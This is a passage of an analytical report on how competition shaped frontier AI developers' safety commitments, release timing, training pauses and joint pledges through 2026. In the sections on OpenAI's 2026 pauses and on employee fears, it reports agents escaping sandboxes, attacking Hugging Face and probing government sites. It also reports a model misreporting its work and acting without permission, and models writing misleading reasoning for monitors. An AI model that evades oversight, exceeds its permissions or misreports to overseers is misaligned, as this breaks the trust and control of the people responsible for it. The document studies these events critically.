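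| OpenAI | April 2025 | No competitor clause | Requirements may change after a rival's release | Shifts at the frontier | Weaker |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Reports on capabilities | Reports on safeguards as well | More detail on safeguard design | Stronger |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | No threshold for harmful manipulation | Threshold added | Wider coverage of severe risks | Stronger |

The companies strengthened their commitments on what to report and which dangers to watch for. The commitments they weakened were mostly ones that could delay a model or make it more expensive to protect. Competition would produce this pattern, because a rival gains much less when a company publishes a report than when that company pauses for three months.

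An outside review reached a similar conclusion. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), an NPR story of 7 July, summarised the review as finding that leading companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols". That phrase could describe anything from a dropped test to a dropped promise to pause, which are very different changes. "Quietly" fits Anthropic's exclusion of insiders, made by amending a footnote, better than it fits version 3.0, for which the company published a long defence.

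### What a company can no longer withdraw alone

By the end of 2026, some of these promises had become law. California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and is due to take effect in January 2027.

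A company covered by these laws can't delete or ignore its framework, but it can still raise a threshold, add a competitor clause or remove a promise to pause, provided it explains the change. Qi points out that SB 53 requires disclosure but not tests of quality. If SB 53 had applied to the old RSP, Anthropic could have made its February revision and justified it with the explanation it published anyway.

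The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A company cannot remove these duties by editing its own policy, but they are broad, and it still has considerable say over what counts as adequate evaluation.

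The law can make a company address risks that it has dropped from its voluntary commitments. OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its voluntary framework, but later published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets California's law and the EU's code of practice. That framework covers harmful manipulation, which overlaps heavily with the persuasion category.

One drawback of keeping two documents is that a regulator would probably find the companies' more ambitious promises much harder to enforce, because those promises appear only in the voluntary document. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it will keep developing the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that exceed legal requirements. Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in a separate compliance framework.

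SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. At the annual revenue rate of $81 billion given earlier, Anthropic would take in that much in less than seven minutes. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or about $2.4 billion for Anthropic at that rate. Only the EU fine looks large enough to outweigh what a frontier developer might gain from an early launch.

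A stricter law could also fail if it took the wrong form. In Qi's model, two firms decide when to release a model that improves with time, and the first to release takes more of the market. A minimum quality standard can make both wait until the socially best moment, but a compulsory waiting period can't, because each firm submits its model earlier to keep its place. If both would have released after twelve months and the law imposes a three-month wait, both finish after nine months and still release after twelve, with worse models. This assumes that a firm can't improve a model while it waits, so a rule that let developers keep fixing safety problems during the review would avoid much of the harm.

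### Learning or loosening

The companies say they revised their frameworks because experience taught them what works. Anthropic (2026) makes this case most fully, in the post announcing version 3.0 of its framework. It had expected capability thresholds to be clear, but they turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high either. A large laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished.

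Anthropic also found that it might be unable to meet some of its future requirements alone. It cites a RAND report in which the highest level of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic says that defining its higher safety levels to be easy to reach would have undermined the spirit of the policy, so it chose to change the policy openly.

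I find this persuasive on the details. Nobody had written such a policy before 2023, and the first attempt at thresholds and test schedules was unlikely to be right. The original policy also achieved a good deal. Anthropic built better filters against weapons misuse to comply with it, and put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, credits such frameworks with laying a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

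The explanation is less convincing for the promise to pause. Uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is a reason to test it better or to act cautiously, as Anthropic says it did with ASL-3, but it doesn't show that pausing is unworkable. Anthropic mainly learned that governments had moved slowly and that rivals might not join a pause. It would probably have had to pause alone, and it removed the promise before ever having to keep it.

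Thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no developer's safety promises were worth anything. The second conclusion seems too sweeping, since Anthropic did build the ASL-3 safeguards. But other companies now have less reason to make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep, and the public has less reason to believe such a promise.

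Openly removing a promise is still better than keeping it in writing and ignoring it. Regulators know that they can't rely on Anthropic to stop while its rivals continue, and the company has told them what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's revision makes continuing the default whenever the evidence about its rivals is unclear. A more cautious revision could have kept the duty to pause as the default and required outside approval to set it aside.

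Anthropic can still choose to slow down. On 30 November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model until at least January. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei described the company's latest voluntary steps as ones "we hope to formalize over time". Version 3.4 of the company's policy, from July, was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. Anthropic could therefore end the delay without amending its policy.

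## What developers did when safety work and release dates conflicted

Anthropic's delay in November 2026 was one of several occasions when a developer had to choose between a release date and its safety work. Since 2022, developers have sometimes chosen the release date and sometimes the safety work. The evidence is uneven because it comes from company announcements, leaks to newspapers and a few documents with reliable dates.

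### Launches under pressure from a rival

Google had a chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but kept it from the public, partly because its mistakes could damage the company's reputation. Three weeks later, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January 2023 the Times described an internal presentation in which Google proposed to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept and to create a "green lane" for faster ethics reviews. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March. Bloomberg, which spoke to 18 current and former employees, reported that the executive in charge of responsible AI had overruled reviewers who thought Bard wasn't ready. She replied that she had taken their concerns to senior leaders, who approved a limited experiment.

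The promise in force, Google's 2018 AI Principles, was weak because it committed the company to strong safety practices but named no test that a product had to pass. Even so, this is one of the clearest cases of competition changing a decision. Google's technology had barely improved between November and January, and its chatbot was still as likely to make things up. The main change was that a rival now had a hugely popular product.

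Anthropic also gave up some restraint that winter. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, to avoid speeding up the field. In March 2023, it explained that it had begun to deploy Claude because "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had narrowed. Once ChatGPT was public, withholding Claude did less to keep the field from speeding up and had greater drawbacks for Anthropic.

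OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. It had promised the White House that it would test its models before release, and its Preparedness Framework was five months old. According to The Washington Post, the company squeezed the framework's tests into one week and planned the launch party before it knew the results. A member of the team responsible told the newspaper that they hadn't skimped on the tests, but conceded that this was not the best way to do them. OpenAI therefore kept its promise in a narrow sense, but with the date already fixed, acting on a bad result would have been very awkward.

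In April 2025, eight people told the Financial Times that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate its newest models, down from months. Some had less than a week to test o3, a model trained to reason at length. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI said that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it was confident in its checks for catastrophic risks. METR, which tested o3 before its release, wrote that it had done so in a relatively short time and with simple tools for drawing out the model's abilities.

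Comparing o3 with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the cut in testing time. OpenAI had already tested o1, an earlier model of the same kind as o3, but had known much less about what to expect from GPT-4. Automation also saves time. But automated tests check only for problems that somebody has already thought of, and a week of testing will usually miss a danger that takes a skilled tester two months to find.

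Outsiders can spot a late safety report more easily than shortened testing. The companies that made commitments to the White House in 2023 promised to publish a report on every significant new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and its model card, a short summary of the model's tests and limits, 22 days later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. OpenAI published no such document for GPT-4.1 that April, arguing that it wasn't a frontier model. xAI, which had signed the Seoul pledge but not the White House one, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and its model card about six weeks later. A late report doesn't mean the testing was late, but before the reports came out, customers adopting the models and outside experts had to take the developers' word about the testing.

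OpenAI made its most specific promise of safety work in July 2023. It set up a "superalignment" team to study how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far, spread over four years. Both leaders of the team left in May 2024, and the company then disbanded it. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that it never received the promised share.

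No particular move by a rival preceded those refusals. Serving ChatGPT's customers and training new models both took a great many chips. Competition made both uses more valuable, but a monopolist short of chips might have made the same choice. The promise was also vague, because nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%, and OpenAI could have claimed that it meant to deliver most of it in the fourth year.

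In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken ChatGPT on major benchmarks, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. According to Qi, Altman moved resources from planned products to speed up the next release, and the company overruled employees who asked for a delay. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Qi, whose account is second-hand, doesn't say whether the employees wanted the time for safety work. The resources came from other products, and no one has reported that any came from testing. The episode is good evidence that a rival's success can bring a release forward, but it only weakly supports the claim that this pressure reduces oversight.

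### Models that developers limited

In April 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and repair flaws in their own software. About two months later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence that June and judged Mythos to be about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

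A developer with a seven-month lead can wait two months and stay ahead. Anthropic's February policy had promised delay in roughly this situation, and the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model behaves the same way. The Mythos case is good evidence that a company will hold back a valuable model when it is ahead, but it is little guide to what Anthropic would do if a rival were a week behind.

Moonshot limited its Kimi K3.1 Pro in a different way, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement it could have had. Because the weights are public, Moonshot can't block dangerous requests as Anthropic does, so removing the knowledge beforehand is one of the few safeguards available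 to it. Even with this limit, the model led its open-weight rivals.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its own work several times in the second half of 2026 and published its reasons. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the earliest and smallest case, which involved a model built for very long tasks that some employees were using internally. The model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed, so OpenAI withdrew access. It restored limited access after building new tests and a monitor that follows a task from beginning to end. The company published this account on 20 July. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered on the same day that a swarm of its agents was attacking Hugging Face.

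OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the hack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure is about five hours' revenue for OpenAI, which took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter. The delay to research and the new monitoring cost more. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches.

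It is unclear which promise, if any, OpenAI was keeping with the pause. The break-in probably started it, and the Preparedness Framework's duty to halt work on a "Critical" model may have prolonged part of it. Kahn dates the start of the pause to late July, but OpenAI says it determined only on 7 August that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities. However, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

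Astra itself was hardly late. OpenAI launched it on 3 September, 27 days after that determination, and Horne reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it would reach paying users within a week. Fadilpašić stressed in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026) that the company had released the model despite its own warning. However, OpenAI limited the general version to defensive uses and planned to open the stronger functions in stages to people who defend computer systems, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026).

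Altman said in August that a new model was still coming soon and that OpenAI's two-week pause in frontier model training would affect later releases, according to 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. The article, from the Chinese business news service Yicai, also reports that some people took the pause for marketing. Others wondered whether "paused for safety" would become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly, since outsiders can't tell the difference.

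OpenAI's finances fit more than one explanation for the pause. 刘 reports that investors were disappointed with the company's growth. Its revenue had risen 18% in a quarter, while its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic had taken in more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter. This pressure gave OpenAI good reason to keep training, which makes a voluntary pause more impressive, but also good reason to look for a respectable explanation for falling behind. The marketing theory is the least convincing, because the attack on Hugging Face was real and embarrassing. OpenAI was also still limiting its research when it announced the pause. The news site Forkast quoted Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, as saying that "we are very far from everything running back to normal".

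The repairs were insufficient. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Five days later, OpenAI said it had again stopped training its most advanced models and would resume only after confirming the repair and making further deliberate attempts to break the system. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) also reports that the company expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

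Customers barely noticed the pause. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in a Beijing business newspaper, says that ChatGPT and the company's paid services for programmers kept running, and that OpenAI would not restart the training run in which the escape happened. Abandoning a run is a loss for the developer, but a rival's customers can't immediately see or exploit it. OpenAI also remained the judge of whether it had met its own condition for resuming training.

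OpenAI's most expensive act of restraint came on 28 September, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's reason in its title. *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (AFP, 2026) reports that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. OpenAI has often used the conference to launch products for software developers, the customers for whom it competes hardest with Anthropic.

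OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI因安全担忧取消发布GPT-6.1 Astra新模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. However, it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to act without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, who runs safety systems at OpenAI, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and keeping it from being too lazy to get past obstacles.

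This is the best single case of a developer putting safety before a release date, because the model was finished, the launch was weeks away, and OpenAI's main rival was earning more. But the decision also served OpenAI's own interests. Businesses have little use for an assistant that misreports its own work. OpenAI had also just warned several federal agencies about its agents' behaviour on their websites, and another public accident that autumn could have been far more damaging than a missed launch.

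Anthropic was slowing some work as well. 北京商报 reports that it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and paused nonessential training. It had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had broken into outside systems. The newspaper gives no source for the transfer of engineers, so that claim deserves less weight than OpenAI's signed statements. Both companies acted around the time of Amodei's public call for a slowdown, which Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called a rare moment of agreement between rivals. A developer has less to lose from a pause if it expects its main competitor to slow down too, so these cases may reveal little about how either company would behave if it expected to pause alone.

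### What employees fear

Despite these cases, employees with direct knowledge of the unreleased models told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said their leaders no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. Her sources described a debate over whether to restrict future frontier models to internal use and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training.

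OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". It gave the example of its next model, whose training it had delayed to improve security. Anthropic's point about internal models seems right, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from models that no customer had used.

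The story had more than two dozen sources, a large number for reporting of this kind, and many of them risked their jobs. But they mostly feared future decisions. Unlike Bloomberg's sources on Bard, they did not describe a particular launch at which executives overruled a safety team. Their technical claims may matter more for judging how much harm a short test does. They said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If so, testers need more time than they did in 2023, and cutting a test from a month to a week is more dangerous than it used to be. In October 2026, METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring.

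### Separating competition from other causes

Almost every case has at least one other plausible cause.

| Case | Connection with rivals | Other plausible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard, 2023 | Google planned faster reviews within weeks of ChatGPT's success | The public's tolerance of ChatGPT's errors made a flawed chatbot less embarrassing |
| OpenAI's superalignment team, 2023–24 | Rivals made new products and models more urgent | A shortage of chips, doubts about the research, conflict among OpenAI's leaders |
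| GPT-4o, 2024 | Launch came a day before Google's conference | A wish for publicity, and poor planning |
| Shorter tests, 2025 | Several rivals had strong reasoning models | Automated tests, and smaller steps between models |
| Late safety reports, 2025 | Major launches followed each other closely | Ordinary slowness, with no penalty for it |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | A clear lead made waiting cheap | Fear of liability or of government action |
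| OpenAI's pauses, 2026 | OpenAI paused although Anthropic was earning more | Urgent repairs after the break-ins, and pressure from lawmakers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI cancelled the release despite competing for developers | Customers might have rejected an unreliable product |

Some of these causes are hard to separate from competition even in principle. Investors push a company to grow, but they judge its growth against its rivals', as OpenAI's shareholders did in August, so investor pressure is partly competitive pressure. Government pressure is more independent of competition, and in 2026 it was mixed. Condon reports that lawmakers were urging developers to slow down in the same week that President Trump said America would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China.

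A developer may also shorten its safety tests because early ones found less risk than expected. This is reasonable, but from outside it would look much like rushing.

In Qi's model of release dates, a firm without rivals would still release earlier than is best for society, because other people suffer most of the harm from a bad release. In Qi's main numerical example, the best release time is 2.64 units after the start, a lone firm would release at 2.40, and two competing firms release at 0.38. Rivalry therefore accounts for 2.02 of the 2.26 units by which the competitors are early, or about 89%. That share depends partly on the assumption that the first firm to release takes 70% of the market. If it took only 55%, the same formulas would put the competitive release at about 1.05.

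Judging how much competition mattered in a real case requires knowing when the company would have released the model without rivals. Nobody can observe this, so the best substitute is a comparison with similar releases made under less pressure. The Bard case comes closest to providing one, because Google had the same kind of product before and after ChatGPT's launch.

The known cases are also a biased sample, because companies announce their pauses but seldom disclose that they cut a test short. If 20 out of 100 launches involved shortened tests, staff leaked five of these, and companies announced all five of their safety delays, the public would hear of five cases of each, even though shortened tests were four times as common. The early record probably leaves out many complaints, because until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who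 refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The bias can also run the other way, since a developer that quietly extends its testing rarely makes the news, and a resentful former employee may describe an ordinary disagreement as a scandal.

### Measuring the effect

Qi makes several predictions that researchers could check with public data. One is that releases should cluster, because each firm hurries when another is about to launch. Qi calls November 2025 the most striking confirmation, saying that xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models "within six days". But the dates in the paper span twelve days, from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the 12th to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the 24th.

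Such a cluster could fairly easily be a coincidence. If four companies each released a model on a random day in every 60-day period, all four launches would fall within twelve days about 3% of the time. Over two years, the chance of this happening at least once would be roughly 30%. Companies also time launches around the same conferences and customer budgets, which makes clusters likelier even without a race.

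Qi also expects developers to release models more often as they gain rivals, and points out that GPT-3.5 came 29 months after GPT-3, while GPT-4 came only four months after GPT-3.5. But money and chips also became far more plentiful over that period, so the time between releases would probably have shrunk somewhat anyway. A more specific prediction is that a firm with a large advance will wait longer to release it than a firm with a small one, which has to release before rivals catch up. Anthropic's handling of Mythos fits this prediction, but a single case can't test it. None of these predictions is directly about safety work, since a company could release models more often and still test each one thoroughly.

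The most useful figure would be the number of days between giving testers the final model and releasing it. Researchers could compare this with how close the nearest rival was, measured by the gap in benchmark scores or the days until the rival's next launch. They would have to compare similar releases by the same company, because a minor update needs less testing than a new model. They would also have to control for how dangerous each model is, because a model with alarming new abilities takes longer to test and is probably further ahead of its rivals. Larger leads could therefore coincide with longer testing even if competition had no effect.

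Researchers could avoid that problem by recording how much testing a developer planned before it knew of a rival's launch, and comparing the plan with the testing it did. If developers cut planned tests mainly after a rival's unexpected launch, competition would be the likely cause. If they cut tests about as often at other times, impatience or better tools would explain more of the cuts. The record should also include planned tests that developers extended.

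Even with good data, researchers could need years to determine whether competition shortens testing. Suppose that tests last 30 days on average, typically vary by about 12 days between releases, and are 6 days shorter when a rival is close. Researchers would need about 63 releases with a close rival and 63 without one for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Four developers that each made eight comparable releases a year would take about four years to produce that many. If a close rival shortened tests by 12 days, about 16 releases of each kind would be enough, and one year might suffice. Outside evaluators working within the companies could collect the test dates without publishing anything about the models, but they would need access to the original test plans as well as the final reports.

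## Joint pledges and common rules for slowing down together

A developer that cuts its tests short because a rival is close might finish them if the rival had to finish its own. How to get both companies to finish their tests depends on which game they are in.

In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement to hold back needs penalties, because each developer gains by racing whatever the other does. In the version of the running example where the risk is 2% whether one developer races or both do, a developer gains 7.8 by breaking an agreement that its rival keeps, and 9.8 by breaking one that its rival has already broken. A penalty above 9.8 would make holding back the better move in both cases.

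In a stag hunt, a developer gains nothing by racing against a rival that is holding back, so it needs assurance that the rival will hold back. If the risk is 15% whether one developer races or both do, a developer should hold back when it is at least 57% sure that its rival will. Suppose it is only 40% sure, and then an inspector finds nothing wrong at the rival. If the inspector catches half of all developers that race and never accuses one that doesn't, the clean report raises the developer's confidence to 57%, which is just enough. A fairly poor inspection can therefore prevent this race, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would do nothing without a penalty.

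Developers in a game of Chicken need a rule that either settles who yields or binds them both to hold back. In the running example, A and B could toss a fair coin. The winner races and gets 7.8, and the loser holds back and gets −11.8, so each expects −2 before the toss. This is much better than the roughly −8.4 each expects in the mixed equilibrium, where neither knows who will yield. If both held back, each would get 0, but either could then gain 7.8 by racing, so a rule binding both would need a penalty larger than 7.8. The coin toss needs no penalty because the loser would fall to −15 by racing anyway, and the winner would give up 7.8 by holding back.

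The coin toss is an example of a correlated equilibrium, which the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator picks a combination of moves at random, using probabilities that both players know, and tells each player only its own move. The result is a correlated equilibrium if each player does best by following the advice when the other does too. Traffic lights work the same way. A driver who sees red has good reason to stop even with no police around, because the cross traffic has a green light.

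A mediator can do slightly better than a coin flip by sometimes telling both developers to hold back. Suppose it does so 17% of the time and otherwise picks one at random to race and tells the other to hold back. When a developer is told to hold back, there is a 29% chance that its rival was told the same. Its expected payoff is about −8.4 whether it obeys or races, so it has no reason to disobey. Before the draw, each developer's expected payoff is about −1.7. If the mediator told both to hold back more often than this, a developer told to hold back would do better by racing. No mediator can help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer told to hold back always gains by racing.

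No board of directors is likely to risk its company's future on a coin toss. The developers could take turns instead, with a different one going first in each generation of models, but that works only if going first doesn't create a lasting lead. They could also agree that the leader always waits, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, though each company would then have a reason to hide how advanced it was. Or the winner of the toss could pay the loser 9.8, which would leave both with −2 either way. All these arrangements still expose the public to a 2% risk in every round. A common rule that held both developers back would remove that risk, and most of the public debate in 2026 was about common rules and checks.

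### The pledges of 2026

In July, employees of frontier developers issued the first joint appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the whole industry control the speed of automated AI research. More than 1,200 people had signed it by 29 July, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (2026). The signatories included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

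The employees who signed the statement can't bind their employers, and they asked only for the means to slow down. But John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a good reason for signing. He wrote that the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. In a stag hunt, each developer must be willing to hold back, know that the others are willing, and know that the others know this too. Schulman added that he would like developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

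Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was his worry about the agents that attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make each model safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it, without halting training. His three steps were evaluators inside each company, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

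*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the replies came within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening, Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said "the details need working through". None of the three set a pace or a date. Only Anthropic took on a definite duty that day, which was to admit the evaluators. Berkowitz pointed out that it was still unclear whether the companies even agreed on what "slow" meant.

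Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to turn regulation to their advantage.

Whether that test is fair depends on which game the companies are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, sincere and cynical companies would both refuse to slow down alone, so a refusal would not show that a company was insincere. Sacks has a stronger point if the companies are in a stag hunt, because their leaders had just told each other in public that they wanted to slow down, and a company that believed the others should have been willing to start. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra 16 days later, and Anthropic delayed its next training run in November, so the companies partly met the challenge. But each acted alone and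 remained free to speed up again.

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes it, each company agreed to put four layers of oversight in place:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats
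- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They said they were "committed to doing this", but they did not agree to penalties or to publishing the auditors' findings. None of the four layers requires a company to stop if an audit goes badly. The text says only that turning the steps into law might eventually be sensible.

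Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, wrote that the United States would stick to self-regulation. That was evidently the intention, as the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but noted that it left other questions open.

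The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

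| Pledge | Whom it binds | Duties | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | Nobody | None | Nobody | None |
| Amodei's essay and the replies, 12 September | Anthropic | Admit embedded evaluators | The evaluators | Damage to its reputation |
| White House accord, 29 September | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Four layers of controls and audits | Each company's own team and board committee, and an outside auditor | No penalty |
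| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate", and shared alerts | Outside testers, where companies use them | A safety group says it lacks teeth |

Anthropic has begun to carry out its part. In his November essay, Amodei says that embedded evaluators have started work at the company. He also welcomes White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He outlines a possible federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a provision for pacing the frontier. The accord covers much of the testing and auditing and some of the provision for embedded evaluators. The speed limit and the pacing provision would be new, and only those two would limit how fast a company could develop AI.

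### Audits without a speed limit

A developer with better safety controls can still go as fast as it likes. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each developer gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

Gan models the accord's audits as an increase in the computing power that developers put into safety research. Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%, because racing developers also put more into capability research. Under the model's formulas, the risk would have fallen to about 46% if they had kept their capability research share unchanged. The extra capability research therefore cancels about a quarter of the improvement. A safety share of 10% would leave the risk at 67.5%.

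Audits might also make safety research more productive, for example by showing researchers which of their methods fail. If each month of research yielded 25% more safety knowledge, the risk would fall to 63% if the developers kept the same speed. But they would again speed up, and the risk would settle at about 66%.

A common rule on research combined with the 25% safety share would lower the risk to 4.1%. Most of the difference between that figure and 53.6% comes from how fast the developers were already racing, and much less from the extra speed that the audits provoke. The accord could therefore do a fair amount of good and still leave most of the danger in place. Turning its four layers into law wouldn't change this, because each company could still choose its own speed.

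The advantage of a common rule doesn't depend on assuming a 75% risk at full speed. If that risk were 25%, the rule would reduce it to 3.8%. Gan also varies how long the takeoff period would last at full speed, from 9 to 36 months. If the contest for the prize stays equally sensitive to speed, the risk is between 66% and 79% with racing and between about 4% and 10% under the common rule.

Two features of the model probably make audits look less useful than they are. First, its developers earn nothing from customers during the race, so they lose nothing by moving all their remaining computing power into research. A real company that did this would lose its revenue and would probably speed up less. Second, the model leaves out the auditing itself. If an auditor found that an AI system was deceiving its monitors and the board delayed the release, the audit would slow that developer down. The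 accord makes such a delay possible but doesn't require it.

### Antitrust law

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a joint limit on research would be such an agreement. In September, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The companies promised to discuss safety controls and not speed at the accord's regular meetings, but even these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, according to a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring that Gan cites.

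Good intentions may not protect competitors from antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous structures, but the Court would not accept a defence that rested on competition itself being unreasonable. In 1969, the big American car makers settled a case in which the Justice Department accused them of conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment. That allegation gives officials some reason to be suspicious when competitors offer to slow down together.

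Not all cooperation is illegal. Gan points to Justice Department guidance under which officials judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A limit on research also differs from an ordinary cartel's limit on output. In the model, developers use 45% of their computing power to serve customers when racing, and almost 95% under the strictest common rule. Customers would have more of today's AI but wait longer for something better. The model doesn't include prices, so it can't show whether they would be better off.

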